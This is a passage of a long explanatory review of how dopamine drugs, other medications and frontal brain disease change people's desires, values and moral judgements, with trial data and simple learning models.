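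The leaflet for pramipexole wrongly described impulsive behaviour as "uncommon", which means that it affects fewer than one patient in a hundred. The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), admitted the error, which dated back to at least 2021, and said it would change the word to "common". Even the corrected label may understate the risk. On the usual European scale, "common" side effects occur in between one in a hundred and one in ten patients, but about one in six patients in DOMINION had a disorder. Each of the four behaviours on its own does fall within the "common" range.

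A correct leaflet helps only if someone points it out to the patient. Parkinson's UK's *Spotlight on impulse control behaviours and disorders in people with Parkinson's* notes that the MHRA has advised doctors since 2007 to warn everyone on dopamine drugs. In the charity's 2025 audit, one patient in four had no record of such a conversation in the previous year.

European regulators adopted a broader warning for ropinirole in February 2026. EMA's *Scientific conclusions and grounds for the variation to the terms* cites reports of violence towards people and animals, and adds aggressive behaviour to the listed impulse control disorders. Aggression is hard to explain by the idea that these drugs magnify ordinary pleasures, and looks more like disinhibition. It might also have a separate cause, since the same document links it to psychotic reactions.

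The MHRA also began reviewing its warnings for all eight dopamine agonists in March 2026. No outcome had come to light by early December. TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's summary of the agency's October bulletin, *MHRA safety roundup* (2026), mentions no dopamine agonist, and neither does its November summary.

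## Placebo-controlled experiments and trials of drugs that alter desire

The surveys are strong evidence that dopamine agonists cause gambling, overspending and compulsive sexual behaviour in a minority of patients, but they don't explain how. Experiments can come closer to explaining it. Typically, researchers give volunteers the drug on one day and a placebo on another, without telling them which is which, and compare their choices. Each volunteer serves as his own control, and his choices aren't affected by knowing that he has taken a drug reputed to make people reckless.

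Two main explanations have come from this work and from less tightly controlled comparisons of patients on and off their medication. One is that the drug distorts what people learn from winning and losing. The other is that it makes rewards more tempting without making them more enjoyable.

### Learning too little from losses

Dopamine cells fire in a burst when something turns out better than expected and briefly pause when it turns out worse. Neuroscientists call the gap between outcome and expectation a prediction error. Many think the bursts train the brain to repeat a choice and the pauses train it to avoid one. A drug that stimulates dopamine receptors continuously could mask the pauses, so that a patient would still learn from his wins but less from his losses.

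In *By Carrot or by Stick* (2004), Frank, Seeberger and O'Reilly tested this idea on 30 people with Parkinson's disease and 19 healthy people of similar age. Participants saw pairs of Japanese characters, tried to pick the correct one in each pair, and were then shown whether they were right. Which character was correct varied from trial to trial according to set odds. In the easiest pair, character A was correct 80% of the time and character B 20%.

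Someone can come to prefer A to B by learning that A usually wins or by learning that B usually loses. To find out which had happened, the researchers then paired A and B with other characters and stopped giving feedback. A person who had learned from wins should pick A whatever it was paired with, and a person who had learned from losses should avoid B.

Patients on their medication tended to be better at picking A, and patients off it tended to be better at avoiding B. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but neither half was significant alone, and the analysis included only nine patients in each condition. A second task, with 17 patients on medication and eight off it, gave the same pattern. The effect on losses also appeared during training. When patients off medication switched to the other character in a pair, 62% of their switches came after an "Incorrect" the last time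 they had seen that pair, compared with 49% for patients on medication.

The medicated patients generally learned about as well as the others, reaching the required standard in about as many trials and with similar overall accuracy. Frank and colleagues excluded anyone who scored below 24 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, and the groups had similar estimated IQs, averaging between 112 and 120. But the IQ estimates came from a reading test that indicates a person's level before the illness, so they can't show that anyone's current reasoning was intact.

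This was not a placebo-controlled trial. Patients were always off their medication in the second session, so practice could explain part of the difference, although the healthy participants did not improve between sessions. Every patient took levodopa, but only some also took an agonist, the type of drug that causes most of the trouble.

More direct evidence about agonists comes from young patients who had never taken medication for Parkinson's disease. *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease* reports that treatment made them better at learning from rewards, worse at learning from punishments, and keener on novelty. These patients had no addictive behaviours, so this change in learning can't be enough to make someone a gambler. In patients who do gamble or shop compulsively, agonists seem to speed up learning from gains, and the striatum responds to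 outcomes as if they were better than expected.

Other results suggest the opposite. *Effects of Dopamine on Sensitivity to Social Bias in Parkinson's Disease* (Djamshidian, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2012) compared 26 patients who had impulsive or compulsive behaviours with 27 who did not. On medication, the impulsive patients learned more from negative feedback and less from positive feedback, and off medication they did the reverse. The task also involved judging emotions, which may have affected the results. Still, if blunted learning from losses were the main cause of these disorders, patients who have them should show it.

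### A losing bet that looks like a winning one

A simple calculation shows how a change in learning could make someone gamble. Suppose a bet wins 10 with probability 0.4 and loses 10 with probability 0.6. On average it loses 2. A learner keeps a running estimate, *V*, of what the bet is worth, and after each result *r* he moves the estimate part of the way towards it:

*V* → *V* + *α*(*r* − *V*).

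The difference *r* − *V* is the surprise, and the learning rate *α* is the fraction of the surprise that he takes on board. Let the rate be *α*<sub>+</sub> for good surprises and *α*<sub>−</sub> for bad ones. As long as *V* lies between −10 and 10, every win is a good surprise and every loss a bad one. The estimate stops drifting when the expected upward and downward movements are equal:

0.4 *α*<sub>+</sub>(10 − *V*) = 0.6 *α*<sub>−</sub>(10 + *V*).

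If the two rates are the same, they cancel, leaving

4 − 0.4*V* = 6 + 0.6*V*, so *V* = −2.

The learner has the right answer and should stay away. Now suppose that a drug cuts the rate for bad surprises to a third of the rate for good ones. Then

4 − 0.4*V* = 2 + 0.2*V*, so *V* = 2 ÷ 0.6 ≈ +3.33.

The estimate will still rise and fall with each win or loss, but it will hover around 3.33. The learner now values a bet that loses him 2 on average as if it paid him more than 3.

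A smaller drug effect would be enough, because with these odds the bet starts to look worthwhile once the learning rate for bad surprises falls below two-thirds of the rate for good ones. Since only the ratio matters, tripling the rate for gains would inflate the estimate as much as cutting the rate for losses to a third. The evidence that agonists weaken learning from losses is therefore compatible with the evidence that they speed up learning from gains, and either effect could lead a patient to gamble.

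This learner wants only money, before and after the drug, but he has made a mistake about how to get it. If someone showed him an accurate record of his bets and he believed it, he would have no reason to carry on. The drug has changed how he values a means without giving him a new final goal. His intellect isn't entirely spared, because predicting what an action will bring is part of intelligence as Bostrom defines it, even if an IQ test wouldn't detect the fault.

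By the same calculation, once the patient stops taking the drug and his learning rates are equal again, each further bet closes a fraction *α* of the gap between his estimate and −2. If *α* is 0.1, the estimate will on average turn negative again after about ten bets. But he has to place those bets to learn from them, and if he stayed out of casinos he would go on overvaluing gambling. George's longing to gamble disappeared within two days of stopping his agonist, which seems too quick and too complete for relearning. A lasting overestimate would more easily explain why some patients in Corvol's French study still had a disorder a year after stopping, though a lingering habit would explain it too.

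### Wanting without liking

*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes how experiments on rats changed researchers' minds about dopamine, which most neuroscientists in the 1980s thought produced pleasure. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do, so their faces give some indication of what they enjoy. Berridge and his colleagues destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the striatum of some rats. The animals never again ate or drank of their own accord, but they licked their lips as usual when the researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more eagerly, but they showed no sign of enjoying it more.

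Robinson and Berridge concluded that dopamine produces incentive salience, or "wanting", which makes a reward, or anything that signals one, grab attention and draw the animal towards it. This can happen in people who don't feel a desire. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a dose of cocaine too weak to feel, or another for salt water. They insisted that both buttons were worthless and that they had sampled them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more often.

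Evidence from Parkinson's disease fits this account reasonably well. Patients short of dopamine rate milkshakes as highly as other people do, even when they are too apathetic to seek rewards. Before treatment, they are less likely than other people to have addictions. After a dose of levodopa, patients with compulsive behaviours release more dopamine in the striatum than other patients do when they look at pictures related to their compulsion. In patients who take far more levodopa than prescribed, dopamine release correlates with how much they want the drug but not with how much they like it.

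Suppose that, unlike in the betting example, a gambler correctly values the bet at −2, but a slot machine's lights and sounds add a pull worth 5. The total is +3, so he plays. Showing him his losses won't help much, because he was never wrong about them. George, who "logically knew it was time to quit", sounds much more like this gambler than like the learner who thinks he has found a good bet.

| | Distorted learning | Stronger pull of cues |
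|---|---|---|
| What the gambler thinks the bet is worth | Too much | Possibly the right amount |
| What he needs to have experienced | Wins and losses on that kind of bet | A cue he connects with reward |
| Effect of showing him his losses | Should stop him, if he believes the record | Probably small |
| After the drug stops | Fades as he learns from new results | Fades with the drug, unless the brain has become sensitised |

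Gambling may be especially tempting on this account. Rats are more attracted to a cue that leads to food half the time than to one that always does, and slot machines are designed to pay out unpredictably. But Robinson and Berridge developed their theory to explain drug addiction, in which repeated doses leave the dopamine system oversensitive for months or years. A man whose urges disappear in two days doesn't seem to have that kind of lasting change. The agonist was more likely boosting the pull of gambling directly for as long as he took it.

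Activating cells in a rat's amygdala can change what the rat wants. In one experiment, researchers activated these cells whenever a rat encountered a rod that gave it mild electric shocks. Normal rats avoid such a rod after one or two touches, but these rats kept returning to it and climbed over a barrier to reach it, though the shocks seemed as unpleasant to them as ever. Rats that received the same stimulation paired with sugar pursued sugar and ignored cocaine, while those that received it paired with cocaine did the reverse.

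So the same change in the brain can draw an animal to very different objects, depending on what it is doing when the change occurs. This may help explain why one patient on an agonist gambles and another shops. The shock rod is also a problem for psychological hedonism, because the rats worked for something that gave them only pain. A hedonist can reply that this pull is not a desire. That is somewhat plausible when a rat only hovers near the rod, but less so when it gets over a barrier to reach it.

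A pull that doesn't depend on any belief about money or pleasure is closer to a new final goal than the learner's mistake is. Whether it counts as one depends on what we mean by "goal". The gambler pursues the machine and feels drawn to it, but he may not endorse the pull, and when he reflects on what he wants, he may reach the same answer as before.

### Levodopa and risk in healthy adults

Parkinson's disease damages the dopamine system, so experiments on healthy people make it easier to isolate the drugs' effects. The Society for Neuroscience's *High Levels of Dopamine May Lead to Increased Risk-Taking* (2015) summarises the best-known one, which Robb Rutledge led at University College London. Thirty healthy adults played a gambling game twice, once on levodopa and once on placebo. In some rounds they chose between a small certain gain and an even chance of a larger gain or nothing, and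 in others between a small certain loss and an even chance of a larger loss or nothing.

In *Dopaminergic Modulation of Decision Making and Subjective Well-Being*, Rutledge and colleagues report that participants on levodopa gambled more often for gains, but no more often to avoid a loss. The increase didn't depend on how much bigger the prize was than the certain sum. A changed taste for risk explained these choices less well than what the researchers call Pavlovian approach, an automatic tendency to move towards a possible reward, which is very similar to incentive salience. The odds never changed, so learning can't have had much to do with the effect.

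The players also rated their happiness throughout the game, and these ratings fit the theory less well. On placebo, large wins made people happier than small ones, but on levodopa, small wins made them just as happy as large ones. If dopamine affects only wanting, it shouldn't have made small wins more enjoyable. The result is awkward for Robinson and Berridge's theory but doesn't refute it, because they could answer that a happiness rating reflects expectations and mood as well as pleasure, and isn't equivalent to a rat licking its lips.

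A different model can produce the same choices. *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency for learning* describes a learner with two opposed pathways, one for the benefits of an action and one for its costs. When dopamine is high, the learner gives more weight to the benefits. The model reproduces the extra gambling for gains without assuming any automatic approach. On this view, the drug makes people give more weight to possible gains, whereas on Rutledge's view it makes them approach gains without weighing benefits against costs.

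Rigoli, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) tried to isolate the effect more precisely in *Dopamine Increases a Value-Independent Gambling Propensity*. They gave 32 healthy adults 150 mg of levodopa on one day and placebo on another. In each round, participants chose between a certain sum, *A*, and an even chance of double that sum or nothing. Both options were worth *A* on average, so neither choice was a mistake. This design avoids the ambiguity of a low score on the Iowa Gambling Task.

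Leaving out a small adjustment for the range of sums on offer, they modelled the extra appeal of the gamble as

*kA*² + *μ*.

The first term depends on the size of the stake, and a player with a positive *k* prefers to gamble for larger sums. The second term is the same for every stake and represents the player's general attraction to gambling. Rigoli and colleagues concluded that levodopa raises only this general attraction.

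The evidence for that conclusion is rather thin. Levodopa did not significantly increase gambling in the group as a whole. It did so only in the lighter half, for whom the fixed dose was larger relative to body weight. Rigoli and colleagues checked seven measures of behaviour for an effect that depended on weight, and found one, in the overall percentage of gambles. If the seven tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be

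1 − 0.95<sup>7</sup> ≈ 30%.

The fitted value of *μ* itself did not change significantly. The researchers had good reason to expect weight to matter, because it had mattered in Rutledge's experiment.

Even if the effect is real, it has two possible explanations. Levodopa may have made the players more optimistic, so that they overestimated their chance of winning, which would be another mistake about means. Or it may have made them more curious to see a surprising outcome, in which case they were gambling partly for the sake of gambling. Rigoli and colleagues mention both possibilities and can't choose between them.

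Other experiments found little or no effect. Symmonds, Wright and colleagues (2013), in *Assaying the Effect of Levodopa on the Evaluation of Risk*, gave 100 mg of levodopa in two placebo-controlled studies of 20 people each and found no systematic effect on attitudes to risk. A larger experiment, *Baseline impulsivity may moderate L-DOPA effects on value-based decision-making*, gave 150 mg to 87 adults and found no overall effect on impulsive choice, though levodopa reduced risk-taking for gains in the more impulsive participants. People may choose most impulsively when dopamine is very low or very high, so the same dose could make one person more impulsive and another less. This explanation could be true, but it is hard to refute because almost any mixture of results would fit it.

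Levodopa is also less risky for patients than dopamine agonists. In *Dopamine Agonist Increases Risk Taking but Blunts Reward-Related Brain Activity* (2008), Riba, Krämer and colleagues gave healthy volunteers the agonist pramipexole. Compared with placebo, the volunteers made riskier choices in a lottery, but parts of their reward system responded less to unexpectedly large wins. In gamblers with Parkinson's disease, by contrast, agonists seem to increase the striatum's response to outcomes. Riba and colleagues suggested that people on the drug seek bigger wins to make up for a dulled response. If so, they want the same satisfaction as before but need to win more to get it.

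Costello, Berry and colleagues (2021), in *Disrupted reward processing in Parkinson’s disease and its relationship with dopamine state*, pooled 55 studies with 1,638 patients and 940 healthy people. Patients gave rewards 0.57 standard deviations more weight on their medication than off it, and responded to them 0.36 standard deviations more vigorously. On medication, their weighting of rewards did not differ significantly from that of healthy people. So for the average patient, the drugs seem to restore normal weighting of rewards rather than exaggerate it.

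If either explanation is right, patients with an impulse control disorder should differ from patients without one. In 13 studies that compared them, the average difference was almost zero (−0.02 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.43 to 0.39). This result supports neither explanation, but it combines tasks that measure different things. Slow learning counts as impairment and unusual keenness on rewards counts as the opposite, so a group with both features could average zero. In the nine studies of learning alone, patients with a disorder did worse by 0.32 standard deviations, though this could also be due to chance. The typical study in the review was far too small, with only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a real effect.

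### Tavapadon

Tavapadon, which the United States approved in September 2026, could help test whether the D3 receptor is responsible for these disorders, because it stimulates the D1 and D5 receptors rather than D2 and D3. Ciccone quotes Hubert Fernandez, who led the trials, as saying "the hope is to avoid the baggage that comes with D2 stimulation".

Three placebo-controlled trials supported the approval. *Fixed-Dose Tavapadon for Early Parkinson Disease (2026)* reports TEMPO-1, in which 354 people with early disease took tavapadon and 175 took placebo for 27 weeks. TEMPO-2 tested a flexible dose in 304 similar patients. *Tavapadon as Adjunctive Treatment for Parkinson Disease (2026)* reports TEMPO-3, in which 507 people whose symptoms fluctuated during the day took tavapadon or placebo alongside levodopa for 27 weeks. Movement improved in all three trials. The most common side effects were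 nausea, headache and dizziness, and involuntary movements were also common among patients on levodopa.

Impulse control disorders are not among the common side effects listed for any of the trials, and the abstracts for TEMPO-1 and TEMPO-3 give no separate count of them. Corvol's French figures allow a rough estimate. At 119 new cases per 1,000 person-years, about 6% of patients on an older agonist would develop a disorder within 27 weeks. The same rate would give about 21 cases among the 354 people on tavapadon in TEMPO-1. At the rate for patients who never took an agonist, the placebo group would have had about two.

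A trial of this size could therefore have detected a risk as high as that of the older drugs, if the investigators asked every patient directly. If they waited for patients to mention a problem, they could easily have missed most cases. Many patients also stopped early. In TEMPO-2, 24% of patients on tavapadon dropped out because of side effects, compared with 4% on placebo. No trial compared tavapadon with an older agonist, so none can show that it is safer. The American label still warns of compulsive gambling and shopping, as the labels of the older agonists do.

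The learning theory doesn't clearly predict that tavapadon will be safer, either. In one common version, people learn from gains mainly through D1 receptors and from losses mainly through D2 receptors. Tavapadon would then not affect learning from losses but might speed up learning from gains, which in the betting example would inflate the value of a bad bet just as much. If patients who take tavapadon long-term rarely gamble, that would be evidence for the D3 explanation and against this version of the learning theory.

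### Drugs that weaken a want

Semaglutide, a treatment for diabetes and obesity, imitates a gut hormone that reduces appetite. In a placebo-controlled trial published in 2025, Christian Hendershot and colleagues tested whether it also reduces the desire for alcohol. They gave weekly injections for nine weeks to 48 adults who had alcohol use disorder but were not seeking treatment. Before and during treatment, participants came to a laboratory where they could drink alcohol if they wished.

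Participants on semaglutide drank less in the laboratory, by about half a standard deviation, and reported less craving from week to week. At home they drank on as many days as the placebo group but had fewer drinks on those days. They seem to have started drinking as often as before but stopped sooner.

These drinkers had not sought help to quit, so stronger willpower is an unlikely explanation. The fall in craving suggests that they wanted alcohol less, as the smokers with insula damage wanted cigarettes less, although the change was much smaller. But semaglutide often causes nausea, and someone who feels slightly sick may drink less without caring any less about drinking. As with the smokers, it is also unclear whether the drinkers lost a desire for alcohol for its own sake or only as a means to comfort.

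Degarelix, a prostate cancer drug, rapidly shuts down testosterone production. In 2020 Valdemar Landgren and colleagues in Sweden reported a trial in men with paedophilic disorder who had contacted a telephone helpline. Twenty-five men received a single dose of degarelix and 26 received a placebo. The researchers scored each man's risk of offending from 0 to 15 by adding ratings for paedophilic disorder, sexual preoccupation, poor self-regulation, low empathy and the man's own estimate of his risk.

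After two weeks the average score had fallen from 7.4 to 4.4 on degarelix and from 7.8 to 6.6 on placebo. Adjusted for starting scores, the difference between the groups was 1.8 points, and slightly larger at ten weeks. The drug reduced the ratings for paedophilic disorder and sexual preoccupation. It made no detectable difference to self-regulation or empathy.

This result is unusually helpful for separating the five readings. Degarelix apparently weakened the men's sexual urges without restoring control or concern. The strength of a desire can therefore change while control and concern stay roughly the same, at least as far as these ratings could detect. This suggests that a treatment can work without restoring either, even though many of the men with acquired paedophilia may have lost one or the other.

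An important weakness of the trial is that many of the men could probably guess which treatment they had received, because 88% of those on degarelix had a reaction at the injection site, compared with 4% on placebo. This matters because the ratings depended heavily on the men's own reports. Two men on degarelix also went into hospital with suicidal thoughts, so the treatment is not harmless.

Neither trial included a test of IQ, memory or reasoning among its main outcomes. A few weeks of semaglutide or one dose of degarelix may well spare intellect, but these results don't establish that. Testosterone supports sexual desire in general, so degarelix most likely weakened the men's attraction to children along with all their other sexual desires. It did not give them a different sexual interest.

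## Altered values in frontotemporal dementia and after prefrontal damage

Degarelix weakened men's sexual urges without detectably changing their empathy, whereas patients with frontotemporal dementia often lose empathy early. Frontotemporal dementia is a group of diseases in which nerve cells die in the frontal and temporal lobes, and the first signs are often changes in how the patient treats other people. It is the most common dementia in people under 60, and patients die within roughly eight years, according to Scientific American's *When Character Crumbles*.

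Most of the research is on behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD), which changes conduct and concern for others before it impairs memory. Some is on the semantic variant, in which patients gradually lose the meanings of words and their behaviour often changes too.

### How bvFTD begins

Frontotemporal dementia first damages the insula and neighbouring frontal regions involved in emotion, according to *Divergent Thinking Abilities in Frontotemporal Dementia*. Viskontas, Possin and Miller, in *Symptoms of Frontotemporal Dementia Provide Insights into Orbitofrontal Cortex Function*, trace the first symptoms to the orbitofrontal cortex and a network that includes the insula, the striatum and the inner surface of the frontal lobes. The schoolteacher's tumour, the smokers' strokes and the gamblers' tablets each affected some part of these regions, whereas the dementia affects several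 parts together and then spreads.

Doctors diagnose bvFTD largely from behaviour. The 1998 criteria required a decline in social conduct, poor regulation of personal conduct, blunted emotions and loss of insight. Under the revised criteria, which Katya Rascovsky and colleagues published in 2011, a patient needs three of six features: disinhibition, apathy, loss of sympathy or empathy, compulsive or ritualistic behaviour, changes in eating, and poor executive skills on tests with memory and spatial ability relatively spared. Apathy, a general loss of motivation, is the most common first symptom, according to *An Evidence-Based Review of the Psychopathology of Frontotemporal Dementia*.

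These criteria make some of the evidence circular. Loss of empathy and a relatively good memory both count towards the diagnosis, so a group of bvFTD patients will tend to show that combination. A patient whose memory and social behaviour declined together would be more likely to be diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease. The combination is real in the patients who have it, but we can't estimate how often frontal degeneration produces it by studying patients from a bvFTD clinic.

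Patients seldom complain about the change. *Loss of Insight and Functional Neuroimaging in Frontotemporal Dementia* suggests that many of them are aware of their symptoms but unconcerned. Others don't seem to notice. *Acquired Extroversion Associated With Bitemporal Variant of Frontotemporal Dementia* describes a shy 66-year-old schoolteacher who began seeking out strangers, flirting with workmen and forcing sweets on people. When doctors asked, she did not agree that her personality had clearly changed. In Frankfurt's terms, such patients look like willing addicts or wantons. It is hard to tell which, because a patient who sees no change has no reason to form a view about it.

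### Changes in politics, religion and taste

The neurologist Bruce Miller noticed that several of his patients had changed their politics, their religion, or the clothes and food they liked. To find out how common this was, he and his colleagues studied 72 consecutive patients with frontotemporal dementia (*Neuroanatomy of the self*, 2001). A social psychologist read their charts and picked out those whose political, social or religious values had changed dramatically. Changes in style of dress also counted, according to the American Academy of Neurology's *Researchers Discover Mind's Key to Self-Image* (2001).

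Seven patients had changed in this way. The worst damage was in the right frontal lobe in six of them and in the right temporal lobe in the seventh. The gourmand study left open how likely the damage is to produce the change. Here, six of the seven patients with mainly right frontal damage had changed (86%), compared with one of the other 65 patients (under 2%).

With so few patients, the true rate could be well below 86%. The side of the damage may also have affected what the psychologist could find in the charts. Patients with mainly left-sided disease tend to lose language, and someone who can barely speak may not be able to tell anyone that he has changed his politics, although losing language wouldn't hide a change in clothes or food.

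One of Miller's patients was an estate agent who gave up designer clothes for cheap ones and gaudy beads, and French restaurants for fast food. Her taste in food changed in the opposite direction from that of Regard's journalist, though both had damage on the right side of the brain. She may not have acquired a new final goal. If she had dressed well to impress clients, she might have stopped because she no longer cared what they thought.

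The case of a 40-year-old man is harder to explain as a loss of restraint. He had been tight-fisted, short-tempered and puritanical about sex, but became easy-going and sexually experimental. He seems to have endorsed his new values, because he urged his children to adopt them, which loss of restraint alone would not explain. But he also lost one job after another for irresponsible behaviour and blamed his employers, which he would not have done before.

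Miller reported that the patients who changed had relatively normal memory and language. This finding does not cover reasoning or planning, and the man's work record suggests that his judgement had suffered.

A few patients have developed more unusual values. *Neuroanatomical and cellular degeneration associated with a social disorder* describes one whose new values centred on positivity and on the physical and behavioural features of pigs, and another who compulsively pursued goals related to positivity and spirituality. These look more like new final goals than anything a dopamine agonist has produced. However, the first patient had severe cell loss in the front of the temporal lobes, and damage there often destroys knowledge of what words and things mean, so we can't assume that this patient's intellect was intact.

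### New crimes

In *Criminal Behavior in Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, Liljegren, Naasan and colleagues (2015) looked for criminal behavior that began during dementia. They searched the notes of 2,397 patients at a San Francisco clinic for words such as "arrest", "shoplifting" and "trespass", then read the notes that contained them. They counted illegal acts and breaches of decorum that could have led to legal trouble.

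| Diagnosis | Patients | Any criminal behaviour | Criminal behaviour as first symptom | Reported to police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bvFTD | 171 | 37% | 14% | 20% |
| Semantic variant | 89 | 27% | 8% | 15% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 545 | 8% | 2% | 5% |

The types of crime also differed. Patients with Alzheimer's disease mostly broke traffic laws, and their thefts could come from confusion. An 83-year-old woman took a pie from a shop because she had returned an earlier one and staff had told her she could exchange it another day. Theft, sexual advances and public urination were more typical of bvFTD. A 59-year-old woman visited the same private property every day because she enjoyed it, even after being warned that she would be prosecuted. She also liked emptying bags of rubbish from a moving car and watching each piece bounce.

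Some of these patients could plan. A woman with the semantic variant took plastic bags into shops to hold what she intended to steal, and opened unlocked cars to take the loose change. By the action-based standard, this is good evidence of desire, because she used her beliefs about bags and car doors to get what she wanted. She had become obsessed with sweets and was drawn to shiny objects, so some of her desires had probably grown stronger, and she also seems to have stopped caring that the money belonged to other people.

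A keyword search could exaggerate the gap between the diseases. Misconduct counts towards a diagnosis of bvFTD, so doctors who suspect the disease are likely to ask about it and record the answer. But *Guilty by suspicion?* describes a study that used a standardised interview with carers and still found crimes in 54% of 32 patients with bvFTD and 12% of 33 with Alzheimer's disease. Liljegren and others later studied Swedish patients whose diagnosis had been confirmed by autopsy. *Neurodegenerative Disorders in Criminal Offending and Cognitive Decline Among Aging Inmates* gives their figures as 42% for frontotemporal dementia and 15% for Alzheimer's disease.

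### New art

Frontotemporal dementia can also lead people to take up a harmless new pursuit. Friedberg, Pasquini and colleagues reviewed the records of 689 patients for *Prevalence, Timing, and Network Localization of Emergent Visual Creativity in Frontotemporal Dementia* (2023) and found 17 (2.5%) who had developed a new skill in visual art, begun producing far more of it, or changed their style. Eight had the semantic variant and three had bvFTD. They painted, quilted, sculpted and made jewellery, often in bright colours, and rarely made human faces their subject.

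Eight of them had no earlier interest in art, seven had some, and two were already artists. Most began at about the time of their first symptoms, and four began before any symptoms appeared. For the eight newcomers, at least, the desire to make art looks new, though Friedberg and colleagues suspect that it emerges only with a latent talent or an encouraging environment. Even if the newcomers had an unused talent, the desire itself would still be new, as it was for the gourmands.

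The new artists were less cognitively impaired than most patients. Friedberg and colleagues compared them with 51 patients who had the same diagnoses and equally severe disease but had not taken up art. The artists averaged 27.1 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, against 22.7 for the others, and they remembered word lists and drawings better. But their language was impaired, and they could name only about 10 of 15 pictured objects.

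Friedberg and colleagues proposed that the dying regions normally suppress visual areas at the rear of the brain. In healthy people, activity in one of these visual areas tends to fall when activity in those regions rises. The regions that had shrunk most showed this relationship in all 17 artists, but also in 45 of the 51 other patients. By chance alone, all six patients without it would be in the non-artistic group about one time in six. Even if the theory correctly explains why a patient might become an artist, it doesn't explain why so few do.

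The new interest can come with much less welcome changes. *Artistic craving in fronto-temporal dementia* describes Patrick, a physiotherapist who began decorating hats and remaking his own clothes. He was also drinking more, devouring ice cream and making sexual jokes, and one of his patients accused him of inappropriate behaviour. His visual and spatial abilities were intact at diagnosis, but his vocabulary and executive skills were failing.

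### Moral dilemmas in frontotemporal dementia

Case histories can't easily show whether a patient no longer knows what is wrong or knows but doesn't care. Mendez, Anderson and Shapira (2005), in *An Investigation of Moral Judgement in Frontotemporal Dementia*, tested both possibilities in 26 patients with the frontal form of frontotemporal dementia, 26 with Alzheimer's disease and 26 healthy people.

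Participants first rated how wrong it was to do 24 things, such as selling someone a defective car or ignoring a hungry stranger. The three groups gave similar ratings. Then they heard two dilemmas. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless the participant hits a switch that sends it towards one workman instead. In the second, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Participants had to repeat each dilemma in their own words before answering.

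| Said they would | Frontotemporal dementia | Alzheimer's disease | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the switch | 21 of 26 | 23 of 26 | 26 of 26 |
| Push the stranger | 15 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 5 of 26 |

The patients who would push explained that they were saving more lives. They showed little hesitation and no discomfort. Mendez and colleagues concluded that these patients still knew the moral rules but no longer identified emotionally with the stranger.

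These results do not show that the disease had converted the patients to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall results. A utilitarian would hit the switch, but five of the patients refused, while every healthy participant agreed. That difference could be due to chance, but it is the opposite of what a conversion would produce. The study also selected patients using the 1998 criteria, which require emotional blunting, so unemotional answers were to be expected.

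Poor impulse control is another possible explanation, because the patients with frontotemporal dementia did worse than those with Alzheimer's disease on a test of holding back a response. But within the frontotemporal dementia group, patients who would push the stranger did not differ significantly on any cognitive test from those who would not.

### Moral dilemmas after ventromedial damage

In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007), Koenigs, Young and colleagues asked similar questions of six people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides of the brain. Four had had a burst aneurysm and two had had surgery for a tumour, all as adults. Their damage was stable, and they had taken full IQ and memory tests.

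| Patient | IQ | General memory | Working memory | Executive tests | Loss of empathy (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 143 | 109 | 124 | Normal | 3 |
| 2 | 91 | 59 | 102 | Normal | 3 |
| 3 | 104 | 74 | 105 | Normal | 3 |
| 4 | 106 | 109 | 124 | Normal | 2 |
| 5 | 109 | 105 | 102 | Normal | 3 |
| 6 | 84 | 96 | 88 | Impaired | 3 |

The memory scales, like IQ, have an average of 100. A psychologist who did not know the purpose of the study rated each patient's empathy from interviews and relatives' reports, with 3 meaning a severe loss. Most patients' embarrassment and guilt were similarly blunted. Patient 1 had a severe loss of empathy despite an IQ that fewer than one person in 200 reaches. The phrase "normal IQ" overstates how well the group's intellect was preserved, because two patients had poor memories and a third failed the executive tests.

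The six patients, 12 people with brain damage elsewhere and 12 healthy people read 50 scenarios, each ending with a question of the form "Would you … in order to …?" The groups gave similar answers to the 18 scenarios with no moral element and to 11 moral ones like the switch. But the ventromedial patients had about three times the odds of saying yes to the other 21, "personal" scenarios, in which the participant would have to do something emotionally repellent, such as pushing a person off a bridge.

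The difference came entirely from 13 personal scenarios on which ordinary people disagree, such as smothering one's own baby to save a group of people. The ventromedial group said yes to each of these more often than either comparison group did. All six patients said no to the other eight, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, as did nearly everyone else. Koenigs and colleagues suggested that the patients fell back on rules they still knew, such as saving as many people as possible. Following those rules leads to the usual answer when an act is plainly selfish, but to an unusual one when lives are at stake on both sides.

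Other researchers have since repeated the basic result. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that they also found that healthy people sweat slightly when they consider such harms, and that those who sweat more are less willing to endorse them. Ventromedial patients don't show this reaction before endorsing such a harm.

### What a "yes" means

The philosophers Kahane and Shackel (2008), in *Do Abnormal Responses Show Utilitarian Bias?*, objected that many of the 50 scenarios don't set the general good against a duty, so saying yes to them isn't necessarily utilitarian. In *Koenigs et al. reply* (2008), Koenigs and his co-authors re-sorted the scenarios as their critics proposed and found the same increase.

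That answers the objection about the scenarios, but people can still give a utilitarian answer for different reasons. Someone may care more than most about saving lives, or less than most about the person he would have to kill. Wiech, Kahane and colleagues point out in *Cold or calculating?* that such judgements may come from a weak aversion to harming others. The patients would have gained a value in the first case and lost one in the second.

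The same ventromedial patients behaved differently when money was at stake. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. The patients rejected more unfair offers than other people did, giving up money each time. Koenigs and colleagues attributed this to poorly controlled anger. *The role of social cognition in decision making* notes that reduced emotion alone can't explain both results, and that nobody in the dilemma studies had to act on their answers.

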